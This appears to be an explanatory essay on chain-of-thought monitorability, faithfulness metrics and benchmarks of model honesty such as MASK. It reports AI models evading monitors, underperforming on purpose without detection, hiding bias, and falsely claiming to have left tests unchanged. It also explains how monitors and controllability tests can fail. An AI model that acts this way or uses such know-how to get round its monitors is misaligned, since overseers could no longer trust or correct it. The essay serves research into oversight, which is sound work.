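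Even within one test, the measured faithfulness rate depends on how the responses are judged. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced cases and got overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On cues that appealed to an authority, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but mentions of the cue were rare, and the judge found only 31% of them. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their conclusions held when they repeated the comparison on chains of thought that didn't contain the cue's words. Still, a ten-point difference between two models in two different papers may reflect only the choice of judge.

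To find out which tests of faithfulness are accurate, researchers need chains of thought whose faithfulness they already know. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen and colleagues (2025) had experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, give a reason for each verdict and identify the steps that supported it. Experts can spot a step that contradicts the answer or a conclusion that the earlier steps don't support. But they can't see the model's computation, so they could mistake a plausible rationalisation for the real reasoning as easily as a monitor could.

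Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), whose work *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes briefly, construct tasks in which the model's output can reveal which intermediate computations must have taken place. Researchers can compare the written steps with those computations and check whether a faithfulness metric scores the written reasoning correctly. This is more reliable than an expert's reading because it doesn't depend on how plausible the text seems, but it only covers steps the model couldn't have done without. A professor's opinion or a preference in an email can change which answer the model favours without leaving such a trace in the output, so a metric that did well on these tasks would still need separate testing on such influences.

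## How much reasoning leaves no written trace

METR's reply depends on models being unable to do complicated work without writing it down. The architecture of a standard language model imposes a limit of this kind. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make that limit central to their case for monitoring, arguing that long serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.

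### Why long reasoning passes through text

Reasoning is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. A network can add 200 separate pairs of numbers at the same time, but it has to follow 200 instructions in order if each one changes what the next applies to.

If a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step, the model can do at most 100 dependent steps before it outputs a token, however long the prompt is. A layer can use whatever the lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, so a lot of information moves along the text without appearing in it, but every such move goes up at least one layer. Once the model outputs a token, that token becomes input, and the model can do up to 100 more steps that build on it.

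If each layer performs one serial step, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in a single pass, and the result of step 100 can reach step 101 only through the token the model writes. A problem with D serial steps therefore takes a model with L layers at least D/L passes, with a written token between consecutive passes. A 1,000-step problem would take the 100-layer model at least ten passes and nine intermediate tokens. Real chains of thought are far longer than this minimum, presumably in part because a token carries so little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas the final layer's activations for that token consist of thousands of numbers.

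Like METR, Korbak and colleagues expect the more severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to involve elaborate planning. If the planning is long enough, some of it has to appear in the text.

Because of the limit, the answer to a long enough problem must depend on the text, but people may not be able to read the steps. Models write recognisable language because they learned from people, and the architecture doesn't require them to keep doing so. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes one type of unfaithful reasoning in which the model needs the tokens to reach its answer but the words don't reflect the computation. The limit also doesn't force a model to write out short reasoning, such as a coding agent's decision to edit a test.

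### Layers used more than once

A model with recurrent depth passes activations from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it runs some of its layers again before it outputs a token. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, gives the example of a 100-layer model that goes through its layers twice and might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model. The smaller model needs less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

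Looping lets a model do more serial work between one token and the next. With two rounds of 100 layers, the 1,000-step problem needs four intermediate tokens instead of nine. With ten rounds, it needs none. A looped model may still write out its reasoning, but it can complete more steps before it has to.

A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. Davies and Bearman describe a range of designs, from models that need text for anything beyond a single pass to research models designed to work without any. They know of no confirmed case of a leading developer deploying a model designed to work without text.

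### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Understanding AI* later stated without qualification that Astra uses recurrent depth.

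OpenAI has confirmed less than that. The short training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, whose audit runs to mid-October 2026, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looped design. But it had confirmed the effect that people feared from such a design, writing in the system card that Astra's monitorability had fallen substantially and that the set of tasks it can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

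Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the critics that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki is a co-author of Korbak's paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report changes of this kind.

His figure is compatible with looping, since a model with as many layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice and stay within it. If the figure is right, it rules out the extreme case, in which a model loops so many times that it hardly needs text. But the figure covers only the number of steps, and overseers also need to know what a model can accomplish in them. A better-trained model may solve a problem in 100 layers that an older one couldn't solve in 200. Critics quoted in *Understanding AI* are also less worried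 about Astra's loops than about later models that might use many more.

### Capability without a chain of thought

Researchers can measure how much a model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately and counting how often it is right. METR did this for its clues, and its reassuring result applied only to the clues that required written reasoning. As models get better at answering without it, fewer clues require it, and the result covers less of what models do.

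*Understanding AI* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. The difference in success rates depends on Fable's rate. If Fable solved 20% of tasks this way (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve 68% (odds of 2.15 to 1). If Fable solved 1%, Astra would solve about 8%.

A high score on problems solved without written reasoning doesn't show that a model leaves its reasoning out when it can write. People who can do a sum in their heads still write it down for a teacher. An overseer can use the score to judge how difficult a task has to be before the absence of reasoning from the text counts as evidence that the model didn't do that reasoning.

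### Control over the text

The other proxy for monitorability is controllability, a model's ability to make its chain of thought less useful to a monitor. Researchers can't easily test this under realistic incentives. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, which instead measures whether a model follows instructions about how to word its reasoning. The test pairs each problem, taken from one of five existing benchmarks, with one instruction, such as reasoning only in lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

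OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models among the 13 the company tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may not have counted that model, then a year old, as current. But Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models tested and still gives 15.4% as the top score, so the discrepancy is unresolved.

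By either figure, the models controlled their reasoning much less well than their answers, for which The Decoder gives compliance rates of 37.8% to 69.3%. The failures weren't due to misunderstanding the task. GPT-5.2, for example, was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake, and then used it four more times.

Larger open models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered the score. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was at the time unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring and proposed tracking it as an early warning.

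Astra's score is the kind of rise that such a warning should catch. Financial Express reports these figures from the system card for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The fixed length matters because models lose control as they write more. In March, OpenAI reported a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 10,000 characters. That is probably well over 2,000 tokens, so comparing this score with Astra's 60.9% would exaggerate the change. The three figures in the table avoid that problem, but they may understate the difference slightly. If Astra writes less than its predecessors, its 1,000-token chains would tend to come from harder problems, which lower the score.

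Following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from misleading a monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own, and that CoT-Control covers only a narrow set of changes and could err in either direction. Davies and Bearman think a model probably needs controllability to deliberately undermine its own reasoning text. The model would also have to use that ability while still completing the task.

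### Measuring monitorability directly

Both proxies concern what a model could do. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, instead measure how well a monitor does when it reads what the model wrote. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the input, as in the hint experiments, and check whether a monitor can detect the effect in the reasoning.
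- In process tests, the problem has known routes to a solution, and the monitor has to tell whether the model took a valid one.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something about the output, such as whether the code games its tests.

They score the monitor by g-mean², which is its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it leaves alone). A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero, because one of the two rates is zero.

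The coding agent from earlier shows how this measure differs from a gain in accuracy. Suppose a monitor flags a run only when the agent confesses to tampering, and the agent never confesses falsely. The monitor scores 0.95 if the agent admits 95% of its tampering, and 0.1 if it admits 10%. These scores would be the same if tampering were ten times as rare, whereas the gain in accuracy would shrink, so the measure is convenient for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. But it undervalues rare, decisive evidence. A monitor that flagged runs by tossing a coin would score 0.25, which is higher than the 0.1 for the monitor that relies on rare confessions, even though every run flagged for a confession did involve tampering and the coin tosses are unrelated to it.

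Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable by these tests. In practical settings, reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone. The tests also identified simple models that researchers had trained to have obscure reasoning, which is some evidence that the tests measure monitorability.

OpenAI has since published most of the test data. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also introduced a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

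### Astra's results

According to the system card passages quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI explains the measured fall by saying that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

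When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no chain of thought, only tool calls. Astra became even harder to monitor when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. In such tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

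OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked for evasion. It also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The same limit follows from the serial-computation argument, but it rises as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

A less monitorable model also makes OpenAI's other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI determined misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often its reasoning reveals it. If two models each misbehaved in 2% of tasks, and one revealed it 80% of the time and the other 40%, the second would receive half as many flags despite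 behaving no better.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra on a hacking task, because it also relied on reasoning traces. Speculation about contacting other agents appeared in 43% of a sample of Sol's runs, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

Other tests in the card measure what the models did, and Astra did better than Sol on those too. Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted target in 55.4% of selected runs, and Astra in none. After hitting a barrier such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. So Astra probably behaves better in many situations, and the drop in flags doesn't have to be an artefact, but the reasoning-based simulation can't establish how large the improvement is.

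The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports in the model's card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### What makes models write less of it down

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first proxy, reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second, controllability.

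Pretraining is measured by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log perplexities on the company's main evaluation data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the models' typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to more than 45% for the recent models.

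Pachocki treats perplexity as the best single guide to how capable models are becoming. If lower perplexity also helps models reason without text, developers can't preserve monitorability just by avoiding loops. They would also have to offset the monitorability lost through lower perplexity, which is the improvement they most want from pretraining.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two go together across models, and concludes that improving one consistently leads to more of the other. The correlation alone can't show that much. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and developers may have changed their architecture and later training at the same time.

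OpenAI claimed in November only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which is compatible with the March study. In that study, the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from a base model. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. Whatever the explanation, the March result was a poor guide to what would happen in frontier models.

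OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that they together indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. One reason for caution is that, according to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors in some tests. For Astra, both proxies rose and measured monitorability fell, which supports OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't show how much each proxy contributed.

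Cost also affects how much reasoning a model writes down. Inc. Russia cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power, so a developer can make its system somewhat easier to monitor if it is willing to pay for the extra computing on every request.

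Training may also restore some of the monitorability it removes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used the mutual-information reward described earlier, which rewards models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. Monitorability improved in all three of the models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. In models they hadn't degraded, the reward made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. It is unclear whether the reward would work on a frontier model that doesn't need written reasoning for most of its tasks. Such a model could learn to write informative reasoning and still do other work without it.

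### What the developers disclose

Outsiders know about Astra's decline because OpenAI chose to report it. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. They rated all three companies as fully disclosing how much monitoring the reasoning adds to monitoring actions alone. They rated all three as partially disclosing four other matters: outside access to raw reasoning and architecture, readability, faithfulness, and how much harm a monitor misses.

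| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | GPT-6 Astra substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly higher than Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | Gemini 4 Argon no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for length |
| Readability | Reports evidence by its own definition | Reports evidence by its own definition | Scores close to the 0–4 scale that Davies and Bearman propose |
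| Faithfulness | Reports some evaluations | Reports unfaithful-thinking scores from an automated audit | No systematic results in its safety reports |
| Harm that monitors miss | Results with and without adversarial pressure | Results on adversarial data and sabotage tests | Results on sabotage tests, an internal codebase and planted temptations |
| Gain from reading the reasoning | Compares monitors with different access | Compares monitors with and without reasoning on one sabotage test | Compares monitors that see actions, reasoning or both |

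Readers can't use the first row to rank the companies, because each company compared its new model with an older one of its own. A small rise from a high starting point could leave a model more controllable than a large rise from a low one. Even the full marks for the last row don't make the results comparable, because the companies used different tasks, conditions and measures. Google DeepMind says Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but calls its reasoning legible and informative, and outsiders have little way to compare that with OpenAI's admission about Astra.

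Most of these results also rest on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Some developers have allowed wider access, giving METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Anthropic has suggested it would generally seek to share architectural information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to risk, but warned that such information could leak.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will deter companies from letting monitorability decline, but they concede that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting a decline and attracting considerable scrutiny for it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has proposed a stronger measure, in which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. None would cross those limits until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought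 monitors.

Greenblatt and colleagues, whose proposal Davies and Bearman summarise, want developers to report opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. This would settle whether Pachocki's factor of two is right. Evaluators would still have to test each new model without a chain of thought to learn how much it can do within that depth.

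## Whether models say what they believe

Someone who sincerely writes "I changed no tests" believes that the tests are unchanged. An overseer who asks whether a coding agent's report is sincere must assume that the agent has a relevant belief, or at least an internal state that functions like one. Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption is right.

### Whether there is a belief to match

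In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares how Bob, a person, and BOT, a simple question-answering system, answer when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. Both reply "Burundi". Bob understands that someone has asked him a question, and he could check a map or argue the point with a friend. The network inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan doesn't rule out beliefs in every system built on a language model. He ties belief to the ability to revise it in light of evidence from the world, which only a whole system could have, not the network alone. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and changes its approach comes closer to this than BOT does.

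*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) starts from a more generous standard, due to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour better than any simpler approach does. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, whether he was in Rome that day, and which town a fan should visit to see where the wedding took place. The answers were consistent, and he argues that nobody could have predicted them without treating ChatGPT as believing that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

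But he sees no reason to think a chatbot wants to inform anyone, because it has no needs that informing people would meet. The only desire he attributes to it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player gives replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. One of those standards is truthfulness, though a user can suspend it by asking for fiction. On his view, chatbots therefore have many beliefs but never assert, advise or warn.

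If Frankish is right, a chatbot can't lie, since it never asserts anything. Its replies could still be evidence of its beliefs, because a player who follows the rule of truthfulness will tend to write what it believes. His argument is weaker for agents. He credits people with richer desires because their words connect with much else they do, and an agent's words likewise connect with the files it edits and the commands it runs.

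In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They cite a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes on its activations recovered the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. A coding agent seems to have them while it works, but its goals come from the user's prompt and each session starts afresh.

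Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs is instability, since a small change in wording can change what a model does. One possible reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. An overseer who catches a model contradicting itself in two conversations can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the model changed its belief, misreported it, or never had one.

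### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn the dispute into a prediction problem. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they collected 16 separate responses, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

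If the model acts on a belief, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability the model states varies around z, and that its decisions follow

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where they fit α and a positive β for each kind of decision. The model is as likely as not to act when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, which gives its implied threshold. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Anyone trying to maximise expected points should accept if the event is more than 20% likely. The threshold is also 20% if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as testing a healthy one, so a coherent model should treat the two problems alike.

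Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number, z, from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their probability threshold for betting was often higher than their threshold for acting on an equivalent instruction. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the paper plots.

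This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of capable models on questions like these. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They used yes-or-no questions that gave the model no reason to mislead anyone. A model playing a consistent character would pass the same test, and the inferred belief would then be the character's.

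### Error, lie and role-play

Suppose a coding agent edits a test and then writes "I changed no tests". The sentence is false, but it could be false for different reasons.

The agent's false statement about the tests is a sincere error if the agent has lost the record of the edit and represents the tests as unchanged. It is a lie if the agent represents the tests as changed and makes the statement so that the developer will accept the code. It is role-play if the developer knows about the edit and has asked for the report that a dishonest contractor would send. The agent then represents the statement as false but doesn't offer it to the developer as true.

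The test files are the same in all three cases, so an overseer can't tell the cases apart by comparing the files. The overseer also needs to know what the agent represents as true and whether it is presenting the sentence as fact. The agent may also have no view on the matter and write the sentence out of habit, and then none of the three descriptions fits.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate lies from errors on a large scale. Each of their scenarios concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that puts the model under pressure to misstate it. Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes the procedure:

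1. Ask the model directly about the proposition three times, in a neutral setting. If the answers vary, the model counts as having no belief.
2. If they agree, ask two related questions. The model counts as having a belief, B, only if those answers are consistent with the first.
3. Give the model the pressure prompt, and have another model extract the position it takes, S.
4. Count a lie if S differs from B.

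This doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model that wrongly believes the rate was 3% and says so under pressure is still honest. About a quarter of the scenarios skip the first two steps because the prompt supplies the fact and the benchmark assumes the model believes it.

The honesty score is the share of responses that aren't lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If a model scores 60% and 30% of its responses are of these kinds, it lied in 40% of all cases, but in 57% of the cases where it had a belief and took a position.

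Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Later scores vary enormously. These come from 500 scenarios that Scale Labs keeps private:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
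| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher for honesty when it reasoned first, but OpenAI's o3-mini did no better with high reasoning effort (46.8%) than with low (49.7%). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study using the MASK method that also found stronger reasoning didn't guarantee honesty.

The spread persists in newer work. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for Code World Model, a coding model. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes seven more runs. Most of the new models followed the original pattern, but two were far more honest than expected from their training compute. Mythos 5.1's poor result on MASK shows that progress isn't steady within one developer's models either.

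A model's MASK score may not predict how honest it is in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as the hidden impostor, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the game's rules allow the impostor to deceive, so an honest model could be good at the role.

### Why labelled lies are hard to obtain

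Some researchers want to detect lies from a model's activations or its answers to follow-up questions. To test a detector, they need responses they already know to be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough of these responses. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

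One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's ramrod posture and the adrenaline in his veins, then had him assure the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the prompt, but it looks like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The model may have become suspicious only because it was asked, so this doesn't prove that it saw the scene as fiction when it replied.

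The same doubt applies to attempts to improve the scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering to raise Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The steered model may have become more honest, or just less willing to play a character. Some of the largest gains were on scenarios whose prompts supply the facts, as the White House prompt does.

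A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues tried to make Gemini lie about its identity by telling it that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning, although strong evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak could make it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. But after MASK prompts, inviting Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. So Smith and colleagues' prompt may have made Gemini sincerely believe it was Qwen. MASK compares a belief elicited in one context with a statement made in another, which can reveal a lie only if the model holds the same belief in both.

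A model may make a false statement by reflex, even when it represents the statement as false. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed the bias. The model may have planned to conceal the bias, or training may only have led it to associate harsher words with some nationalities.

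Wrong labels can make a bad detector look good. Suppose 70 of the 100 responses labeled as lies in a test set are really role-play. A detector that reacts only to theatrical writing would catch those 70 and miss every real lie, yet it would appear to beat a detector that caught exactly the 30 real lies.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its purpose, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) shows how much can depend on such decisions. Its automated judge, Jev, wrongly flagged 13 replies in one part of MASK. In 11 of them, the model had continued a user's draft that contained a false claim. Jev treated this as asserting the claim, whereas the reference judge found that the model had not committed to it.

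Researchers could test a deception detector on cases where the model's chain of thought states an intention to deceive. Labelling these cases as deception is fairly reliable for current models, but a detector that passed the test might only recognise deception that the model had written down. Researchers could also train a known belief into the model, but they would then have to check that the model actually held it.

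Agents may provide better evidence than chatbots of whether models say what they believe. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. For example, if we know that an animal is hungry, we can often infer what it believes from what it does. This is harder with a chatbot, because its desires are also unknown and its only actions are more text. If a coding agent reports that it left the test suite untouched, then restores the original tests just before an audit, it has acted on a belief that contradicts its report. But Smith and colleagues warn that cases arising naturally have many competing explanations, and that current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.

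### Stated confidence

Overseers can avoid most of these difficulties when a model states its confidence as a number. If they know the right answers, they can calculate how informative the numbers were without first deciding what the model believes.

A speaker is calibrated if 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Discrimination is the degree to which a speaker gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora each make ten forecasts and get six right.

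| | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Chance that a right forecast outranks a wrong one (ties count half) | Information about which forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% on all ten | Yes | 50% | 0 bits |
| Ben | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | Yes | 71% | 0.12 bits |
| Cora | 90% on the six right, 70% on the four wrong | No | 100% | 0.97 bits |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who already knows that she is right six times in ten learns nothing more from her stated probabilities. Cora is badly overconfident about her wrong forecasts, but a listener who knows her habits can identify all of them.

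A single score can hide this difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Ann scores 0.24, Ben 0.200 and Cora 0.202. Ben and Cora score almost the same, although Cora's numbers contain about eight times as much information. An overseer who can check past answers should care more about discrimination than calibration, because calibration is easy to correct afterwards, but no correction can add distinctions the speaker didn't make.

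The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer give a second measure of its confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that these probabilities matched accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after later training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities.

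For models that reason before answering, the comparison is harder to interpret. Once the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the probability of the token "B" will be close to 1, even if another run would have ended with C. Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the passages. An overseer would therefore learn more about the model's uncertainty from several independent runs than from the token probability at the end of one run.

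Stated probabilities summarise the rest of a capable model's behaviour well. In the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. They measured predictive power as the amount by which accuracy in ranking pairs of cases exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if the other responses together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 87%, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5%.

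This result shows that the model's stated probability agrees with its decisions, but not that it agrees with its token probabilities or with the facts. A model that was confidently wrong in every response could show the same agreement. Weaker models' stated probabilities matched their decisions considerably less well. In an extreme example from a different kind of self-report, Martorell and Bianchi's small Llama model gave nearly constant ratings.

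### Statements of intention

Before it starts work, a coding agent may write, "I will fix the parser and leave the tests alone." The developer can treat this as a forecast and check it against the log. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that coding agents often write a list of steps and then follow it, but they give no figures.

Even if agents usually left the tests alone after saying they would, that wouldn't show that the statement was informative, since they might do so just as often without saying so. The developer usually asked for the work, so the request already predicts much of the plan. A useful test would compare agents that received the same request but announced different plans.

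An agent can also follow a plan because it wrote the plan down. The plan stays in context and influences what the agent writes next, much as a wrong step in written reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. A plan can therefore predict the agent's actions well without reporting an intention that existed beforehand. It may predict them less well if it drops out of context, or if the agent meets an obstacle the plan didn't cover, such as a test that keeps failing.

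Smolin and Wilder offer indirect evidence on whether models' choices match their words. They cite Pal and colleagues (2025) as arguing that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent, and find that such conflicts are much rarer in the most capable models. They also found that the probabilities a model stated after a passage of reasoning generally predicted its decisions after the same passage better than its decisions after a different one. This suggests that a developer should ask for a plan in the session that will do the work, since a fresh copy of the model may reason its way to a different view. But the decisions in this experiment were answers to single questions, which is very different from an hour of coding. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflects its subsequent behaviour is closer to the agent's case, though it concerns all of the model's reasoning,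 not just announced plans.

Plans that depart from the request are likely to be the most useful to an overseer. If an agent writes that it will change the expected value in a failing test, the developer learns something they wouldn't have predicted from the request and can stop the agent before it makes the change.

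## How imitation and approval training change what models say

A person who writes "I am sure" usually feels sure, but a language model can learn to write the same words without being in that state, by imitating people in pretraining or by satisfying raters in approval training.

### Imitating people

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a model in pretraining to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in one bar will say. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk. Drunkenness would worsen her predictions, so a process that kept adjusting her brain to improve them would steer away from it. By the same reasoning, a model can write an angry letter without being angry. People often predict what an angry friend will do by imagining their own anger, but the supplement argues that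 this works only because people's brains are alike, and that efficient reasoning about an event doesn't usually re-enact it.

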